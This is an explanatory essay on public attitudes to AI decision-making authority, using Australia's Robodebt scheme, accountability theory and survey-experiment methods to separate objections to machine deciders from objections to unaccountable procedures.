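# Do People Object to AI Authority Because It Is Not Human or Because It Is Unaccountable?

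## What are the two objections to being governed by a machine?

Governments, courts and employers use software to make or prepare decisions about who gets bail, a benefit, a visa or a job. AI authority is the power of an AI system to make decisions that bind people or settle their claims. The person the system decides about is the decision subject. Many people say they do not want AI systems to have this power, but their reasons are harder to establish. Some may object to a machine deciding at all, and others to conditions that often accompany automation, such as decisions that come without reasons and that nobody answers for. The two objections call for different remedies, but complaints about real systems usually mix them, as complaints about the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt did.

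### The Robodebt scheme

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), in which the Federal Court approved the latest compensation, describes how it worked. The department took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight. It then compared that figure with the income the person had reported at the time. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the discrepancy. The department treated anyone who failed to do so as owing a debt, and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or a bank account.

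The flaw was that the system averaged annual income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first six months of a year, then claimed benefits for the other six, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the annual total from tax records over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. The system then treats the student as having A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and calculates a debt that does not exist. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, wrote that the problem should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister in charge, because many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work.

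The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then held a public inquiry, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including costs.

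Robodebt's software was very different from a modern AI system. It followed fixed business rules, and the commission described it as "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The case is still useful because it produced the same grievances people raise against AI authority, and official inquiries have documented them in unusual detail.

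### Sorting the complaints

In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Richard Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government departments, compared the new procedure with the old one. Under the old one, matching against tax data turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and compliance officers looked into the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, with software sending the letters and doing much of the calculation. If a claimant did not respond or left gaps, the system filled the gaps with the averaged figure, and in many cases nobody checked its decision.

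Under the new system, the department also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so claimants had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs several years in the past. The first letters did not include the phone number of the team that handled these debts, and many of the people who complained had not realised that the system would average their income.

Another question was who would answer for it. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in corrupt conduct, but it ruled out referring them for criminal charges. One victim called this "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *'Grossly disappointing'*, 2026).

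The five complaints are that a machine decided, nobody checked, the claimant had to supply the proof, the debts were wrong, and no one answered for them. One way to sort them is to imagine a human official doing the same thing and ask which complaints would remain. The department came close to running this test. From July 2015, a year before the online system opened, its staff manually applied the approach the software would later use, working through about 100,000 discrepancies. Someone who received an averaged debt from one of those officers could not have complained that a machine decided, but the other complaints would have remained, and the grievance about proof and error was much the same as for someone who received a debt from the software.

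An objection of that last kind is an agent objection. It is an objection to the decider being a machine, and it would remain even if the machine matched a human in procedure, accountability and performance. An accountability objection is an objection to the lack of reasons, appeal or someone answerable for the decision, and it would apply equally to a human who decided that way. The complaints about the burden of proof and about the missing culprits are accountability objections.

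The complaint that the debts were wrong is separate from both objections. A false debt does the same damage whoever calculates it, and a courteous hearing and a reasoned letter would not make it true. If a machine calculated a debt correctly but sent it out with no reasons and no route of appeal, the complaint about error would disappear and both objections would remain. People's preferences can also depend on more than accuracy. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) found that British respondents still leaned slightly towards public servants when the AI system was exactly as fast and as accurate. Equal accuracy does not isolate the agent objection, though, because respondents may have imagined that the public servant would also listen, and experimenters have to rule out that possibility.

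"Nobody checked" is the hardest of the five to place, because it may mean that no human looked at the case or that no competent check of any kind took place. Commentators on the Royal Commission's report disagreed about which was the problem. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. A researcher in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* argued that the machine had not failed and that people had misjudged what it could do. The history favours the researcher about the cause. Officials conceived the scheme, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left out any mention of averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The lawyer's view is compatible with this, because a human who looked at the student's file might still have noticed that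 the job ended in June.

### What accountability requires

In ordinary political talk, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about a government. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a superior, parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

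Scholars had disagreed over whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens held that it does, because that possibility, even if nobody ever imposes consequences, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He chose "consequences" over the narrower "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but can still get results, and a forum may also reward an actor for good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a mechanism of this kind from accountability as a virtue, the quality of behaving responsibly in office. A survey respondent who calls an AI system unaccountable could mean either.

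The safeguards people usually propose for automated decisions each supply part of an accountability mechanism. Accountability starts with explanation, but according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, Robodebt's letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so recipients could not tell whether a debt was wrong and could hardly challenge it. Better letters would have helped, but an explanation that nobody can question provides only transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability and not a substitute for it.

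Contestability, the decision subject's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, goes much further. A tribunal asks questions and gives judgement, and on Bovens's account, amending the decision already counts as a consequence. But contestability works case by case. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and the government continued the scheme. Someone must also bring an appeal, and Murphy observed that many people who received these demands were poorly equipped to understand or dispute them.

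Human review has a person check the software's output before it takes effect. That person may catch mistakes but need not explain anything to anyone, and can apply a bad rule as faithfully as a program, as the officers who worked by hand in 2015 did. Liability makes somebody pay afterwards, but can do so without producing an account of what happened. The government entered the 2021 settlement without admitting liability, and many of the documents that showed what officials had known became public only through the Royal Commission.

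Even a forum with every formal power can fail if the actor gives it a false account. In April 2017 Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate based on the information the department held. Findings by the courts and the Royal Commission have since superseded his conclusion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Ombudsman and the tribunal among the checks that did nothing to hinder the scheme.

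The two objections can be hard to tell apart when the question is whether a machine could ever be the actor in such a relationship. An AI system can produce an explanation and answer questions about it, but it is much less clear what would count as a consequence for the system. The usual answer is that the agency deploying the system is the actor and takes the consequences, much as an employer answers for its staff. People who accept this can have an accountability objection met while the machine keeps making decisions. Those who insist that the decider itself must stand to lose something by deciding badly have an agent objection, even though they talk about accountability, because no reform of the agency will satisfy them.

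### Procedural fairness

Bovens's mechanism concerns past conduct. Much of what people want from a decision-maker comes before the decision is made. Social psychologists study this as procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the decision process is, apart from its result.

The field grew out of laboratory work that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker did on legal disputes in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's own evidence and arguments. Participants thought a procedure was fairer when the disputants had control over the process, even though a third party decided the case. Later researchers called this kind of control "voice". In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what makes a procedure fair. A fair procedure should treat people consistently, keep out bias, use accurate information,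 allow for correction, consider the concerns of those affected and respect ordinary ethical standards.

Robodebt did well on one item on Leventhal's list, consistency, in the sense that it applied the same formula to everyone, but it failed badly on accuracy and correction. Nothing on the list requires the decision-maker to be human. If people judged procedures by the list alone, a machine that satisfied it should seem as fair as a person, and any remaining resistance would need another explanation.

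Tom Tyler's research on why people obey the law found that they comply partly because they regard the law and its procedures as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) takes this research as its starting point. With Allan Lind, Tyler also argued that being heard matters to people beyond its influence on the result, because they take it as a sign that the authority regards them as members of the community whose views count. A machine that takes in evidence can offer the kind of hearing that leads to more accurate decisions, but people who value being heard as a sign of respect may doubt that a machine can respect them.

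Chen and colleagues discuss two related arguments from legal philosophers. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure treats people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Lon Fuller held that adjudication gives the affected party a special kind of participation, presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Chen and colleagues infer from this that judging by machine is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons. Robodebt's rules could not respond to any argument, but this objection would not apply to a system that could follow an argument and change its decision accordingly. If a person would stop objecting once a machine could do this, the objection is to its performance, and it is an agent objection only if the person would still object.

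The lack of a hearing does not fit Bovens's definition of accountability well, because he classes taking part before a decision as participation, not accountability. It still belongs with the accountability objection, since people would make the same complaint about a human official who decided without listening.

### Seeming legitimate and being legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Whether the decision-maker actually has that right depends on law and political morality, not on what people believe. A claimant who opened a Robodebt letter, assumed that the department knew what it was doing and paid would have seen the department as legitimate, even though it had no lawful basis for the demand. The Ombudsman's 2017 report gave readers some reason to think the debts were sound, but it had no effect on whether they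 were. People can also reject a lawful and accurate system because of what they imagine about it.

Surveys and experiments measure whether people believe an authority is fair. This belief matters because, on Tyler's account, people are more inclined to comply with an authority they regard as fair, and because a government that ignores widespread distrust is likely to suffer politically. But a design might raise fairness ratings by protecting people better or only by looking reassuring, and researchers cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

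### Why the difference matters

A public body can meet an accountability objection by redesigning the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that automated decisions come with a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, a duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman, and a legal change so that former agency heads could face inquiry. Even with all these changes, a machine could still make the decisions. But the commission also wrote, as quoted by iTnews, that a trustworthy system must have "human agency at its centre", which could mean anything from human responsibility for the design to a human decision in every case.

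The second reading may be the only one acceptable to someone with an agent objection, but it requires a lot of staff time. At the old rate of about 20,000 investigations a year, officers would have needed nearly four decades to complete the 783,000 interventions the department planned for 2016–17. A government that mistakes an accountability objection for an agent objection may give up that capacity, or hire people to approve the machine's results, and still leave claimants without reasons or a working appeal. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may provide good appeals and careful explanations and find that people still object to a machine deciding their cases.

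## How can an experiment tell the two objections apart?

The simplest way to look for an agent objection is a vignette experiment, a survey in which respondents read short scenarios whose details vary at random. Half the respondents read that a judge refused a defendant bail, half read that an algorithm did, and everyone rates how fair the decision was. The difference between the two average ratings is the human-AI fairness gap.

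Because chance determined who read which version, the wording must have caused the gap if the sample is large enough. But the gap could still come from an accountability objection. Readers know roughly how a court works, so they will tend to assume that the judge listened to the lawyers, gave reasons and could face an appeal, even if the scenario mentions none of this. They may not assume the same of the algorithm, and may also suspect that it makes more mistakes and that nobody will answer for them. If so, the two groups rated different procedures as well as different decision-makers.

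### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) set out this problem for political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if every reader would form the same beliefs from either one about everything relevant except what the researcher means to vary. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it makes the two groups of readers alike, but they may still imagine different situations.

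In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten characteristics that included its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. These questions were placebo tests, meaning that the label should have had no effect on the answers. In the basic version it affected all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country with closer ties to the United States.

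That inference is reasonable, since real democracies do tend to have those features. Similarly, an Australian who remembers Robodebt has some reason to expect an automated benefits decision to come without an explanation. *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, a University of Maryland thesis, provides some direct evidence that the type of decider affects beliefs about appeals. Participants read that a human or an AI system had hired or rejected them. The decider's effect on how much opportunity they saw for reconsideration depended on whether they were hired or rejected.

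Whether an experiment finds that people trust a machine less than a human could depend on what the researcher calls the machine. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 397 people one of ten terms and found that "artificial intelligence" seemed less controllable than "computer program" and more competent than "decision support system". In a second experiment, 622 people read about work assigned or evaluated by a manager or by a system that was given one of six names. Overall, they rated an "algorithm" as fairer than "artificial intelligence". When the task was assigning work, they trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager, but the difference was not significant for a "computer program".

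Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling people to treat the scenario as abstract did not help. Stating background facts made beliefs about those facts and closely related ones more equal between groups, but not other beliefs. Describing a chance event that decided the matter worked best, such as an assassination attempt that either killed a president and ended democracy or failed.

A researcher studying AI authority could tell respondents that a lottery assigns each case to a judge or an AI system. Respondents would then have no reason to think that the AI system gets a particular kind of case. They could still assume that its decisions can't be appealed, because the lottery affects only which cases it receives. So the researcher mostly has to state such facts in the scenario, and no scenario can state all of them. Dafoe and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended an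 earlier experiment on racial discrimination in welfare. When the scenario said how good a worker the applicant was, respondents held similar beliefs about work history and criminal convictions whether the applicant was named "Latoya" or "Emily", but the name still affected their beliefs about the applicant's childhood and future children. Adding details also makes a scenario less believable. A respondent in 2020 might not have believed that an AI system could follow a legal argument, whatever the scenario said, though one in 2026 probably would.

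### Crossing the decider with a feature

A researcher can separate the objections by independently varying whether a human or an AI system decides and whether an accountability feature, such as an appeal, is available. People who have only an accountability objection will rate the human and the AI system equally when both allow an appeal or neither does, but will rate both lower without one. People who have only an agent objection will rate the AI system lower than the human, and the appeal will not change their ratings. People who have both objections will rate the AI system lower than the human and will also rate either one lower without an appeal.

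A regression puts this in one line:

y = b0 + b1(AI) + b2(feature) + b3(AI × feature)

Here y is the fairness rating. "AI" is 1 for an AI system and 0 for a human, and "feature" is 1 if the scenario says there is an appeal and 0 if it says there is none. The coefficient b0 is the average rating of a human whose decision allows no appeal. b1 is the change in that rating when an AI system replaces the human, still with no appeal, so a negative b1 means the human is rated as fairer. An appeal adds b2 to the human's rating and b2 + b3 to the AI system's, so b3 is how much more the appeal adds for the AI system than for the human, or how much less if b3 is negative. With an appeal, the AI system's rating minus the human's is b1 + b3.

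The ratings in this table, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

| What the scenario says about an appeal | Pattern A: human | Pattern A: AI | Pattern A: gap | Pattern B: human | Pattern B: AI | Pattern B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| There is one | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| There is none | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

In pattern A, readers care whether a decision can be appealed, which adds 1.2 points to the score, but not who makes it. When the scenario doesn't mention an appeal, 75% of readers assume that the human's decision can be appealed, and only 25% assume this of the AI system's. The human therefore scores 3.8 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 4.7 and the AI system 3.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 4.1. In pattern B, 75% assume an appeal in either case, but readers subtract 0.6 points from the AI system's score because it is a machine. Comparing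 a human with an algorithm without mentioning appeals would give 4.7 and 4.1 under both patterns.

When the experiment compares a stated appeal with a stated absence, b3 is zero in both patterns, because the appeal adds 1.2 to each decider's rating. The patterns differ in b1, which is zero in A and −0.6 in B. In pattern B, the appeal raises the AI system's rating from 3.2 to 4.4, but it raises the human's by the same amount, so the AI system still rates 0.6 lower. Someone who looked only at the AI system's ratings might conclude that the appeal had dealt with people's objection to the machine. The AI system with an appeal even scores higher than the human without one, but this shows only that an appeal adds more than the 0.6 gap. Chen and colleagues also make this kind of comparison in their robot-court experiments.

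The meaning of b3 changes if the experiment compares a stated appeal with silence. In pattern A, mentioning the appeal then adds 0.9 for the AI system but only 0.3 for the human, because most readers had already assumed that the human's decision could be appealed, so b3 is +0.6. In pattern B, b3 is zero. If the experiment instead compares a stated appeal with a statement that there is none, a positive b3 would need a different explanation. Readers might think that machines make mistakes that an appeal can fix, or they might value the appeal because a human hears it, in which case the appeal has brought a human back into the decision.

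Even the 0.6 gap in pattern B may not all be an agent objection, because readers might find more than an appeal missing. If they also thought the machine was less accurate than the human, the gap would shrink once the scenario said the two were equally accurate. The gap could also grow if readers had assumed the machine was more accurate.

Sample size is a practical obstacle. In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) reviewed 200 conference papers from 1993 to 2022 and found that studies recruiting online crowdworkers had a median of 276 participants. If 276 people were divided among four scenarios and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for b3 would extend about 0.7 either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish +0.6 from zero. Narrowing it to 0.2 either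 side would take almost 3,500 people.

### Many features at once

Each additional fact a researcher wants to vary multiplies the number of scenarios. To avoid this problem, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between or rate options with many randomly varied features. Researchers can then estimate the effect of each feature.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a 2026 experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. A table showed who made the decisions in each system, how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejected, and which of the following it offered: an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent bias audit. These features can be combined into 144 different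 systems, far too many to test each one on a separate group of respondents.

The main estimate from such a design, the average marginal component effect, is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one level of a feature replaces another, across all combinations of the other features. Offering human re-review raised that probability by 0.156. Having a human decide after AI suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone, raised it by 0.287. Respondents could see the error rate and the route of appeal, so they had less reason to choose the human merely because they assumed a human decision came with better appeals. They could still have expected a human to take more account of their circumstances. Every system on offer used AI somewhere, so the 0.287 figure measures the value of involving a human rather than of relying only on a human.

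Readers can easily mistake these averages for what most people prefer. If three people in five slightly prefer a human but usually choose for other reasons, while the other two always choose the machine, the average effect can favour the machine even though most people prefer a human.

A conjoint experiment can also estimate interactions such as b3. Wang and colleagues found that re-review had a slightly larger positive effect when a human was already involved, by 0.025 in probability, but the interaction was not significant in a logit model, which measures effects on the odds. Small interactions often depend on the scale, but a gap that closes completely is zero on both scales.

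A non-significant interaction may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test for their main question, whether procedures matter more when a system makes more errors. They decided in advance to count a change of up to 0.05 in probability as negligible, and concluded that a change was negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within that range. The choice of 0.05 is a judgement, so they also reported results for stricter and looser limits.

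### Why measuring people's reasons is not enough

Mediation analysis seems to offer a shortcut. The researcher shows people a human or an AI decider, asks how fair and how accountable it seemed, and calculates how much of the fairness gap perceived accountability accounts for. Suppose, in another invented example, that people rate the AI system 0.6 points lower on fairness and one point lower on accountability, and that each point of perceived accountability goes with 0.6 of a point of fairness. Multiplying the one-point accountability gap by 0.6 gives 0.6, which would account for the whole fairness gap.

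Only the first of those numbers comes from random assignment. Nobody randomised how accountable the decider seemed to each reader, so the second is a correlation between readers' accountability ratings and their fairness judgements. A reader who dislikes computers may give low marks on both, and one who has decided that the outcome was unfair may then call the decider unaccountable. To interpret the product of the two numbers as a causal effect, the researcher must assume that, among people who saw the same decider, nothing unmeasured affects both answers and that fairness judgements do not shape the accountability ratings. The data cannot confirm these assumptions. Dafoe and colleagues judge the assumptions behind mediation analysis to be at least as strong as those behind their own approach, and harder to check.

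Randomly choosing who reads about an appeal avoids the problem of correlated answers. This method still requires that reading about an appeal changes only people's beliefs about the appeal. They might also infer that the agency is careful in general, or that its system makes many mistakes.

### What the answer depends on

Researchers define and measure procedural fairness in different ways. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that some computer scientists used the term to mean only which facts about a person an algorithm takes into account, while social scientists usually included things like consistency and the chance to get a decision revoked. In the second experiment by Langer and colleagues, what the system was called affected answers to single questions about fairness and trust, but not scores on a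 seven-question scale of procedural justice.

Researchers study fairness ratings partly because of their link to compliance, as in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, but people can comply with a system they do not accept. In Wang and colleagues' study, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24, and 7.8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Compliance is even weaker evidence of acceptance among benefit claimants, who usually have only one agency to deal with, whereas job applicants can look for another employer.

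Imagined choices can differ from choices with real money at stake. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 British adults to imagine choosing a human expert or an algorithm to invest their money. Participants were told the expected profit and how much control they would have with each adviser. They slightly preferred whichever adviser left them the final say. When another 210 people had a real £1 to invest, control no longer had a significant effect, while profit still had a large one. Neither group showed a significant overall preference for the human. However, participants were choosing an adviser rather than having an official decide their case.

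Schaap and colleagues showed both deciders side by side, which also affects the result. Someone who sees only an AI system may rate it against an ideal, or as fair "for a machine". The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI can look better once people compare it with human decision-makers, even if the system is still biased. Showing each person several scenarios makes the ratings easier to compare but also draws attention to whatever changes between them. Respondents may then guess the hypothesis, but Mummolo and Peterson found little reason to worry that they will help to confirm it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, they repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, and telling people what the researchers were looking for did not change the effects.

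It also matters whether the reader is a bystander or the person the decision is about. Dong and colleagues surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide on welfare benefits, and found that claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept it. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to trade accuracy for speed, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Asking the general public to imagine being a claimant is therefore a poor substitute for asking claimants.

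### Tests for the evidence

An experiment bears on the choice between the two objections to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. Readers learned whether the feature was present or absent, for the human and the AI system alike, and who would provide it. If the only comparison is with silence, a closing gap shows that readers had assumed less of the machine, but not that they would object equally to a human without the feature.
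2. The scenario made the two deciders equally accurate and equal in other relevant ways, and the researchers checked whether readers believed it.
3. The results give the gap both with and without the feature. A higher rating for the AI system is not enough.
4. Where researchers report no gap or no interaction, their estimate is precise enough to rule out one that would matter.
5. Any account of why people object rests on features that the researchers varied, and not only on correlations between answers.
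6. The conclusion stays within what the researchers measured, whom they asked and when. A bystander's fairness rating from 2020 is weak evidence about whether a claimant in 2026 would accept a decision.

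## How strong is the preference for human decision-makers?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing attitudes to human and machine decisions. Few were designed to separate the agent objection from the accountability objection, but together they measure the overall preference for a human. That preference varies widely by task and sometimes reverses.

### Early comparisons of fairness

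Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared how fair people find decisions by humans and by algorithms. All 14 predate the reviewers' March 2021 search, and their results conflict. In several studies of criminal justice and hiring, respondents rated human decisions as fairer. In a study of university admissions, respondents rated the algorithm as fairer in both process and results. Two studies found no significant difference. A survey published in 2020 asked, "Who would, according to you, make a fairer decision ..." AI got 54% of the answers and humans got 33%.

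Differences between tasks explain some of the conflict. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people rated humans and algorithms as equally fair at tasks that need mechanical skills, but humans as fairer at tasks that seem to need human skills. Later studies produced conflicting results about which public decisions people think algorithms make more fairly. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that respondents thought high-impact decisions in health or justice were fairer when automated than when made by humans. Nagtegaal (2021) found that people thought humans fairer for complex decisions and algorithms fairer for simple ones. Both findings could be right, since a high-impact decision can still be simple to make.

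The preference for human decision-makers also depends on which human the machine would replace. In an American experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers. Respondents asked about "a human" have to imagine one, and many probably picture a competent official with no grudge against them.

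### Pooling the experiments

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer research, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that, on average, they responded less favourably to AI than to humans. The average effect was a Cohen's d of −0.21, which means that the average rating for AI was 0.21 standard deviations lower. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.3 points. If one person rates a human and another rates an AI system, the human gets the higher rating about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

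That is a small preference on average, but the effect varies widely between settings. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should usually fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. Based on those figures, the effect would favour the AI in about a third of settings.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to the individual. They sorted 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, by these two conditions. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans everywhere else (d = −0.50). MIT's *How We Really Judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task that meets both conditions, and job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where people resist AI.

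The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper breaks the results down further. These figures exclude eight extreme results. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in a new setting 80% of the time.

| Do people think AI is more capable? | Do they think the task needs individual attention? | Average d | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
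| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row matters most for AI authority because bail, benefits and hiring are all decisions in which people are likely to want someone to look at their particular circumstances. In such cases, believing that the machine was better at the job was not enough to make people prefer it. However, the row rests on only 27 results. The tasks in different rows may also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that a wish for individual attention causes the resistance.

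Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional 93 kinds of decision were. The ratings did not predict where people would prefer AI, contrary to the familiar idea that people accept machines for analytical work and reject them for emotional work. Even for analytical, unemotional decisions, the average preference for AI was slightly negative, at −0.17, though not clearly different from zero.

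Both meta-analyses cover much more than official decisions. Qin and colleagues, for example, pooled studies on topics including restaurant robots, machine-written news and self-driving cars, as well as hiring and policing. The two meta-analyses also contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found that preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found by far the most negative responses to robots. Courts and welfare offices mostly use software, so the disagreement has little direct bearing on them, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single moderator (a study feature associated with larger or smaller effects).

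Zehnle and colleagues' results by field are more relevant to this question than their overall average. In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from her business school, Esade, Valenzuela lists transportation, law and social welfare as the areas with the most negative responses, and business operations and management as those with the least negative. The small overall average therefore probably understates resistance to AI in courts and benefit offices.

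### Have attitudes moved?

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years. The change is clearest in judgements about performance and competence, and Esade dates much of it to the period since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This is consistent with people noticing that the systems were improving. But researchers in 2024 studied different people from those in the 2014 experiments, asked about different products and described them differently, and a meta-analysis can only partly adjust for this.

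Qin and colleagues list no articles later than 2022, so their averages describe attitudes to older AI systems. Someone who thought in 2019 that AI was worse than a doctor at diagnosis might well have changed their mind. That would move them from the third row of the table to the second, where people would still prefer the human if the pattern holds today.

More recent evidence, including Wang and colleagues' 2026 hiring experiment, suggests that the preference persists for serious decisions. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. A strong majority in every country chose the human. Giving respondents a short description of the human's expertise raised the majority by only 3 percentage points,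 while describing the data behind the algorithm cut it by 11. Giving both descriptions cut it by 8.

The difference between those effects fits the problem of information equivalence. Respondents apparently took the human's expertise for granted, so hearing about it changed little, but they had not assumed that the algorithm relied on good data. Part of the preference for humans therefore came from what people assumed about the machine. Most respondents still chose the human after reading about the data, but the descriptions did not mention appeals or who would answer for a mistake, so they could not remove an accountability objection.

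A poll about "AI" in general would not detect this resistance to AI in serious decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. The largest group concerned AI in general, and only 21 dealt with public administration. According to the review, existing research suggests that people are more supportive when AI seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights. Someone can therefore become more comfortable with AI at work while remaining just as opposed to an AI judge.

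### Choosing who divides the money

In most of these studies, the decision doesn't affect the respondent. But in *Ruled by Robots* (*Public Choice*), Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let participants choose the decision-maker that then set their pay. The participants came from the University of Hamburg's subject pool, and 98% were students. A working paper with the same title (Luhan and Chugunova, 2022) came out in March 2022, so the experiment very likely predates ChatGPT.

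Participants first earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid, and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The tasks stood for luck, effort and talent, because people disagree about which of these entitles someone to keep what they earn. One person may think all earnings should be shared equally, while another may think only winnings from luck should be shared. Participants did not know what each kind of token was worth until the end.

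The experimenters then put participants in pairs, showed them both sets of earnings and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. The human was another participant, who was anonymous, had no stake in the result and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said what they thought was fair. If 76% of them had left a given difference in effort earnings unchanged, the algorithm left it unchanged with a probability of 76%. Participants knew that the algorithm used survey data on the same tasks, but not exactly how it worked. If a pair disagreed about who should decide, the choice was random. Each person did this six times with different partners, and one randomly chosen decision determined their pay.

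Participants picked the algorithm over the human decider in 64% of 1,152 choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to prefer the human unless they had reason to fear bias. To test this, they had everyone first choose between two paintings, a trivial choice that can still lead people to favour those who chose the same one. Only some participants then learned which painting their partner and the human decider had picked. Fear of a biased human does not explain the preference for the algorithm, because its share was 63% when these picks stayed secret and 64% when they were revealed. The share also hardly changed with whether the human seemed likely to favour the participant or the partner.

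Participants later saw each decision and rated its fairness and their happiness with it on seven-point scales. In contrast to the earlier preference, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both scales after Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for the decision's effect on the participant's earnings. People who got the type of decider they had chosen were no happier with the decision than those who did not.

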